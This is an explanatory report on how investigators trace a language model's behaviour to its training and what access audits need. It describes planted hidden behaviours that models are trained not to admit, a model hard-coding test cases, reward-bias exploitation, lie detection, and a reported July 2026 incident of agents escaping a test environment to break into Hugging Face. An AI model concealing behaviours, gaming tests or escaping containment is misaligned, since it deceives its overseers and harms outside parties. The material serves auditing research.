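Steering shows that Qwen's Party feature affects its answers about Tiananmen Square, but it doesn't show how Qwen acquired the feature. The feature could have come from any stage of training, as could R1's censorship, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which stage it was.

A second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has a similar feature, but its origin is harder to trace. DeepSeek built this model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from one of its own models. The feature could have come from Alibaba's pretraining data or from those answers, and steering it works the same way in either case.

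Models with different training histories can also have similar mechanisms. The same researchers used features common to Llama and Qwen to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama's activations into Qwen's. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way, even though different companies had trained the two models on different data.

An investigator with earlier checkpoints can check when a direction begins to affect the answers. If subtracting it from the drinks-tax chatbot has no effect before DPO but removes most of the opposition afterward, the mechanism probably formed during DPO. Like other checkpoint comparisons, this identifies the training stage but not the data responsible. In a few situations, activations do contain clues about the data.

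### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The clearest clues come from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both versions of a model. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

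δ reflected the fine-tuning data even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words most closely associated with δ included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send each model five prompts. It identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying specific details was harder, with success rates of 30% for the first agent and 1% for the chat-only agent.

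The researchers think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can predict the examples better by representing finance all the time. In support of this, removing δ made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three tested models better at predicting ordinary text.

This explanation also implies that broad fine-tuning should leave weaker traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic.

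The method could therefore help if the retailers' association had fine-tuned an open-weight model only on its own leaflets. It is much less likely to explain a stance in a general assistant whose developer trained it on many subjects at once. In either case, an investigator needs the weights from before and after the fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find such a direction from just a description of the trait, again as a difference between two averages. Researchers can use the direction to monitor the trait or steer against it.

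An investigator can also use the vector to score training examples, much as Goodfire used a probe to trace harmful compliance in OLMo 2. If the examples score much higher than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. But scoring the examples requires the fine-tuning data, while Minder and colleagues' method requires only the two sets of weights.

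### Predicting the effect of preference data

Goodfire's predictions about preference data combine features with a comparison of chosen and rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations. They grouped features that tend to occur together, since a concept such as "refusing politely" may involve many features. For each preference pair and each group of features, they then calculated:

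u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group

If four of a group's ten features are active only in the chosen answer and one is active only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3, and DPO should push the model toward the group's concept. Because chosen answers may be longer and therefore contain more of every concept, the researchers also compared u for pairs on similar topics with u for the rest of the dataset.

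As mentioned earlier, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed during DPO. A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompts, accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to predict.

The 90% figure has two limitations. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from the preference dataset, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to new kinds of questions. They also used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the results, so a behavior that the SAE has no feature for would be missing from both.

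Sycophancy may be an example. Goodfire expected training on this dataset to make models more sycophantic, but its general tests showed almost no change. The study of Olmo 3 described earlier found that DPO on the same dataset greatly increased how often the model gave in to users' objections. These results are compatible because the two teams tested different models and different kinds of sycophancy. They show that one form of sycophancy can change a lot without much change in an overall score.

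The researchers also tried to prevent unwanted changes, such as DPO's increase in bold text, emojis, tables and other formatting. Removing the formatting tokens from the training signal, or penalizing formatting in the reward, generally brought formatting back toward its level before DPO. This is strong evidence that the formatting in the preference data caused the increase, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

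### AuditBench

Most demonstrations of these methods involve behaviors the researchers already suspected. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help an agent that doesn't know what to look for. Its test models are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation, favoring Russia's interests or agreeing with users who are wrong.

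The researchers trained four models to have each behavior, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior. They then trained every model not to admit to its behavior, using SFT for half of the models and KTO, which also penalizes examples of unwanted answers, for the other half.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 896 runs per configuration.

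| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

With the best tool, a second language model writes many different opening passages, and the model under study continues each one as plain text, without the usual chat format. Models trained on documents often reproduced material that revealed the behavior. The tool doesn't use activations, but it still needs more access than a chat window provides, because the investigator has to control the exact text the model receives.

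The researchers tested five tools that use activations, and the results depended on how they had trained the model. For models trained on documents and then given SFT against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. It barely changed for models trained on conversations and then given SFT, and it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models trained with KTO.

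Those last differences could be due to chance, because each chat-only rate comes from 224 runs. The fall from 35.5% to 22.3% with honesty steering is much too large to be chance. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

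Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. When the tool let it have the model continue plain text but required it to write the opening passages itself, the agent never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs. The automated version helped far more because it supplied many passages without depending on the agent's choices. In other runs, misleading results distracted the agent from better questions, as with the false confessions.

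The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An SAE showed features related to the input and output format of programming contests, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

In another case, the agent used the same kind of clue well. With chat alone, it identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE that showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that didn't require activations.

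The agent in AuditBench only had to find the behavior, not explain where it came from. "Opposes AI regulation" counts as a correct answer even if the agent doesn't know whether documents or conversations taught the model that view. Someone who already knows that a chatbot opposes the drinks tax has completed the same task and still doesn't know the cause.

### Are planted behaviors realistic?

All 56 AuditBench models learned their behaviors from data that researchers made for the purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the behaviors easier to find than ones that arise from ordinary training.

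*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this possibility by teaching small models each of three behaviors in different ways. The behaviors were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military conversations. In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the behavior into part of OLMo 2's original preference data and repeated the DPO stage. In the others, they added the behavior to a finished model.

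The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it at similar rates, because a stronger behavior might be easier to find. The methods based on activations still gave very different results for different versions. In nearly every comparison, the version with the behavior worked into the original DPO data was among the two hardest to identify by steering or by asking an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

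Models that learned a behavior from another model's answers were also hard to interpret. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it, but only 16.3% in models trained on another model's answers. This matters for real investigations because developers often train models on text that other models wrote.

Szablewski and colleagues tested one remedy, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, and their results conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. The added data didn't consistently make behaviors harder to find, and sometimes made them easier to find. The studies used different behaviors and measures, so it's unclear which result is more typical. Szablewski and colleagues also used models with only about 1 billion weights. Still, a method that works on one planted behavior may fail on the same behavior when a model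 learns it another way.

### Explaining activations in words

Activation oracles are usually fine-tuned copies of the model they interpret. A researcher inserts activations into the oracle's input and asks it a question, such as "Is the model against this tax?" This is convenient, but the question itself may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by 10%.

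In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues identified invented and vague answers as major problems. They improved the training in four ways but found only marginal gains in capability. Omissions from an oracle's answer are also hard to interpret, because activations can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

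Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid asking a question by using a *natural language autoencoder*. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds:

reward = −|h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

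The method helped trace a behavior that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the user were a native Russian speaker. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

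The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Anthropic's announcement describes these examples as the cause, while the paper presents them as support for the hypothesis. Retraining the model without these examples would show how much of the behavior they produced.

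The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that appeared for several tokens in a row. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) investigates whether a different reward would help, since a reward for rebuilding single activations may give no credit for some useful information.

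In another test, agents had to find the root cause of a planted behavior. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases in the reward models used for training. The model then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study. However, the autoencoder's describing model started as a copy of the model being tested, so the name may have come from its own weights instead of the activations.

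Some agents could also search the training data. Those with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents with the pretraining, SFT and RL data did worse because they assumed the problem began after pretraining and mostly searched the later data.

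## Combining the evidence and choosing what access to ask for

Most investigators end up with partial answers from several tests and no access to some parts of the system. They then have to decide how strong a claim the evidence supports and which additional access would help most.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | Question it can answer | Test it allows | Usual false conclusion | Who can get it today |
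|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | How often does the behavior occur, and when did it change? | Ask the same questions on different dates | "The chatbot told me why it did it" | Anyone |
| API with an editable system prompt | Does a line in the prompt contribute? | Remove or replace the line | "Removing the line worked, so training played no part" | Paying customers, if they know the exact prompt |
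| Weights | Does the behavior persist away from the developer's servers, and what produces it inside the model? | Run the model locally, steer its activations | "It's in the weights, so the developer intended it" | Anyone, for open-weight models |
| Checkpoints from several stages | At which stage did the behavior appear? | Ask every checkpoint the same questions | "This stage would do the same to any model" | Anyone, for fully open models |
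| Fine-tuning data | Which examples taught the behavior? | Remove or reverse the examples and retrain | "No example shows the behavior, so the data didn't cause it" | Anyone, for fully open models |
| Pretraining corpus | Could the model have learned the behavior there? | Search or sample the text, retrain on altered text | "The phrase is in the corpus, so it came from there" | Anyone, for fully open models |
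| Training code, rewards and logs | Which reward favored the behavior? | Rescore edited answers, train without the reward | "High-scoring answers contained it, so the reward created it" | Mostly the developer's staff |
| Summary of training data | Which sources are worth checking? | None | "The source is on the list, so it had an effect" | Anyone, where disclosure laws apply |

Some of these tests need several kinds of access at once. To retrain a model without suspected preference pairs, an investigator needs the pairs, the checkpoint from just before DPO, the training settings and enough computing power. If the developer releases only the pairs, outsiders can train a different model on them, but the result may not hold for the original.

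### A scale for causal claims

Three phrases are enough to describe how strong most causal evidence is:

- "Consistent with" means that the evidence fits an explanation but also fits others. If a trade magazine is on the list of sites a developer scraped, that is consistent with the chatbot having learned to oppose the drinks tax from it.
- "Located in this part" means that a comparison has narrowed the cause to one part of the system, but not to anything specific within it. The tests of DeepSeek R1 away from DeepSeek's servers located much of its censorship in the weights.
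- "Shown by changing it" means that someone changed the suspected cause, kept everything else the same and measured a different rate. Goodfire's researchers reached this level by retraining OLMo 2 without the suspected preference pairs.

OpenAI's account of its models' goblins falls just short of the strongest level, because the company reports no training run without the suspected reward.

Investigators should state exactly what they changed when they make a claim. If deleting a whole system prompt stops a behavior, that shows the prompt contributes, but not which line is responsible. The scale also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the experiment on bad career advice, retraining showed that the most influential examples had only a small effect.

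### When two causes work together

Two causes can both reach the top of the scale for the same behavior. There may then be no single answer to how much of the behavior each one is responsible for.

Suppose another chatbot for retailers has a system prompt that favors shopkeepers, and its developer also fine-tuned it on several hundred answers written by a trade association. The developer builds four versions, keeping the rest of the training the same, and counts how many of 100 answers from each version oppose the drinks tax.

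| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the association's answers | 20 | 25 |
| With the association's answers | 40 | 70 |

Together, the prompt and the fine-tuning raise opposition by 50 points. If the developer adds the prompt first, it contributes 5 points and the fine-tuning then contributes 45. In the opposite order, the fine-tuning contributes 20 and the prompt 30. The difference comes from an interaction:

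interaction = 70 − 25 − 40 + 20 = 25 points

These 25 points appear only when both causes are present. For instance, the fine-tuning may have taught the model the association's arguments, and the prompt may lead the model to use them.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group among its members, averages each contribution over all possible orders:

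prompt = (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points

fine-tuning = (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 points

The shares are convenient to report because they add up to 50, but the method splits the 25-point interaction equally between the two causes. Removing either cause would eliminate all 25 points, and nothing in the four counts shows that 12.5 of them belong to the prompt.

The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the system. Suppose the fine-tuning had an SFT stage and a DPO stage, and neither had any effect without the other. If the investigator counts the stages as separate causes, the interaction splits three ways instead of two. The prompt's share falls to 5 + 25/3, or 13.3 points, and each training stage gets 18.3, so the prompt seems less important even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

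A report is more useful if it gives all four rates and then picks the comparison that matches the decision. An operator who can edit only the prompt can reduce opposition by 30 points, and a developer who can retrain the model but has to keep the prompt can reduce it by 45, though neither number is the "true" share due to that cause.

Limited access can hide the interaction. A customer with API access could measure only the bottom row of the table and would find that the prompt adds 30 points. Someone who tried the same prompt on another company's model might find that it adds 5 and conclude that it is harmless. Both measurements would be correct for the model tested.

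Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences, because the sampling errors of all four rates add up. With 100 independent answers per version, the standard error is:

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 100] ≈ 0.089

The 95% interval for the interaction therefore runs from about 7.5 to 42.5 points. Halving its width would take 400 answers per version.

### How much access does an audit need?

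For some questions, auditors would do better to ask for more queries than for more access to the model, which is what they usually request. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources together: the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power. The auditor was a small neural network, and its number of weights stood for computing power.

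In the first of three tasks, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally helped, reducing the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger auditing networks. Using a larger auditing network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

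In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input, and the auditor had to detect the switch. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the auditor gives a manipulated response a higher score than an honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so the auditor needed access to more than predictions, but even this access was far from enough to detect manipulation reliably.

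For lie detection, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the auditor judged the reply without seeing that prompt. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The score was 0.92 with that one layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. For Mistral's model, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

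These auditors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the auditors did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training transcripts often made this problem slightly worse, probably because the auditor learned details specific to one kind of lie. An investigator who builds a probe from one set of politically slanted answers should therefore test it on slanted answers of another kind.

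Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, also found that seeing inside a model may add little. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine small networks that predict deaths among simulated patients with brain hemorrhages. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high, and others contained none. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, including 12 in which it had access only to the network's predictions, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. When it had to read the weights without running calculations, it was reliable on a network with 353 weights but not on one with 3,457.

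These networks had at most 20 inputs, so a program could test them thoroughly, which nobody can do with the inputs of a language model. The study also shows that finding a pattern in the outputs may not explain it. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65 because the researchers had simulated hospital records that missed many deaths in this group. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs. But the network's predictions would look the same if these patients really survived more often, so only the patient records could show why the predictions were low.

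### Training data as an untested resource

Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, and they leave it and the weights to future work. Their three tasks ask what a model does or whether an answer is honest, not where a behavior came from. Their measure of computing power also leaves out retraining, which usually accounts for most of the computing needed to prove that something in training caused a behavior. Their results are therefore a good reason to ask for more queries when measuring a stance, but they can't show how much a dataset would help in tracing where that stance came from.

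In a 2025 experiment, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team with only API access failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the successful team had both, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. AuditBench can't answer this question either, because its agents didn't have to trace a behavior to its source.

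### What auditors have asked for

The most detailed request comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who propose that independent auditors check the safety and security of the leading AI companies. Their list of useful access has six categories:

- the system itself, including output probabilities, versions with and without safeguards, fine-tuning, activations, gradients and weights
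- information about the system, including its system prompts, earlier checkpoints, training procedures, logs and records of computing power
- governance records, such as internal reports and decision logs, and interviews with staff
- observation of meetings and everyday work
- complaints from users and correspondence with outside researchers
- public documents

This list includes only summaries of the training data. A separate table sets out four levels of assurance, and auditors get the training data itself at the second level and above. The costs are rough estimates.

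| Assurance level | Duration | Access most useful for tracing a behavior | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, output probabilities, switches for safety filters | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, parts of the training data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, detailed logs | Several million dollars a year |
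| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 1, an auditor could compare checkpoints and test whether a filter causes a behavior, but would have to trust the company's description of its training. At level 2, the auditor could search part of the data. But a sample might miss the few examples from which the model learned a stance, and a company that chose the sample could leave them out.

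The proposal includes biased outputs among unintended behaviors, but covers only those serious enough to risk large-scale harm. It isn't designed for political disputes, and a chatbot's opposition to a drinks tax would probably not qualify.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has asked for access closer to what is needed to trace a cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to investigate serious misbehavior by AI agents, including whether particular RL runs reinforced it. These researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining without parts of the data, which is the only one of these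 steps that could show that the data caused the misbehavior.

### What auditors have received

METR made its proposal after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

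An investigator who can't query a model can still use transcripts to learn a lot about what happened and in what order. But they can't change a suspected cause and see whether the model does the same thing again. Any causal claim that needs such a test depends on experiments the company runs.

Some outside reviewers have no access to the model. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which covers the risks of its models. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments or missing evidence, but they can't catch mistakes in measurements they have no way to repeat.

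### Public release or confidential access

When a developer releases a dataset and its checkpoints, anyone with enough computing power can check a finding, which is how a reader challenged Rosser and Lee's result on bold text. If they had worked at a company under a confidentiality agreement, readers would have had only their account of the result.

Public release also exposes a developer to the most risk over trade secrets, copyright and privacy. Once others have copied the files, the developer can't take them back. API access carries some of these risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders with API access extracted training data, copied a model's abilities or got around its safeguards.

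Confidential access exposes material to only a few people, so a developer may agree to show them things it would never publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest practices from company mergers, such as "clean rooms" where a small team can examine sensitive records without taking copies away. They also describe software that lets an auditor and a developer run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

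The drawback is that the public has to trust the auditor, and the company may influence what the auditor publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence, but they worried that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to another. A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks.

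This overlap is especially large in an investigation of causes. Saying that a stance appeared during preference optimization reveals little about a developer's methods. It is a much better explanation to say that the stance appeared because model A wrote the chosen answers and model B wrote the rejected ones, but this also tells competitors part of how the developer trained the model.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes terms that would make confidential findings more credible. Evaluators should have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the access they had. The letter also calls for companies to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. A second team with the same access could then repeat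 the first team's test, which is the closest substitute for public replication when the data stays secret.

Public release is better for learning how training generally produces behavior, because researchers can correct one another. But for a dispute about one commercial chatbot, confidential access is often the only realistic way to examine the relevant training. Auditors can still publish their questions, the rates they measured and the number of examples they removed. Outsiders could then repeat the measurements on the public model, though not the retraining.

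### Asking for the smallest useful test

A narrow request is easier for a developer to accept than a demand for all its training data. Suppose a closed model opposes the drinks tax in 80 of 100 answers through the API, with no system prompt. An auditor could ask for access in this order:

1. Permission to ask the tax questions of the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. The developer can provide this through its API without releasing weights or data.
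2. For the stage with the largest change, the number of examples about food taxes and the names of the models or people that wrote and graded the answers.
3. Two new training runs from the checkpoint before that stage, one without the suspected examples and one without the same number of random examples. The developer does the training, and the auditor asks the questions without knowing which model is which.
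4. The text of the examples, if the result still leaves several explanations open.

The developer could skip the second step if the stance is already present before fine-tuning, because the auditor would need to look at pretraining instead. The third step provides the strongest evidence and doesn't require the developer to show anyone the examples. If training varies a lot between random seeds, the auditor should ask for several runs of each version.

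A dishonest developer could provide an altered model, or use a different model to answer the auditor's questions. Goyal and colleagues note that activations that are consistent across several layers are harder to fake than an answer. An auditor who doubts the developer's honesty should ask for the activations as well as the answers, even though the answers alone are enough to measure the stance.
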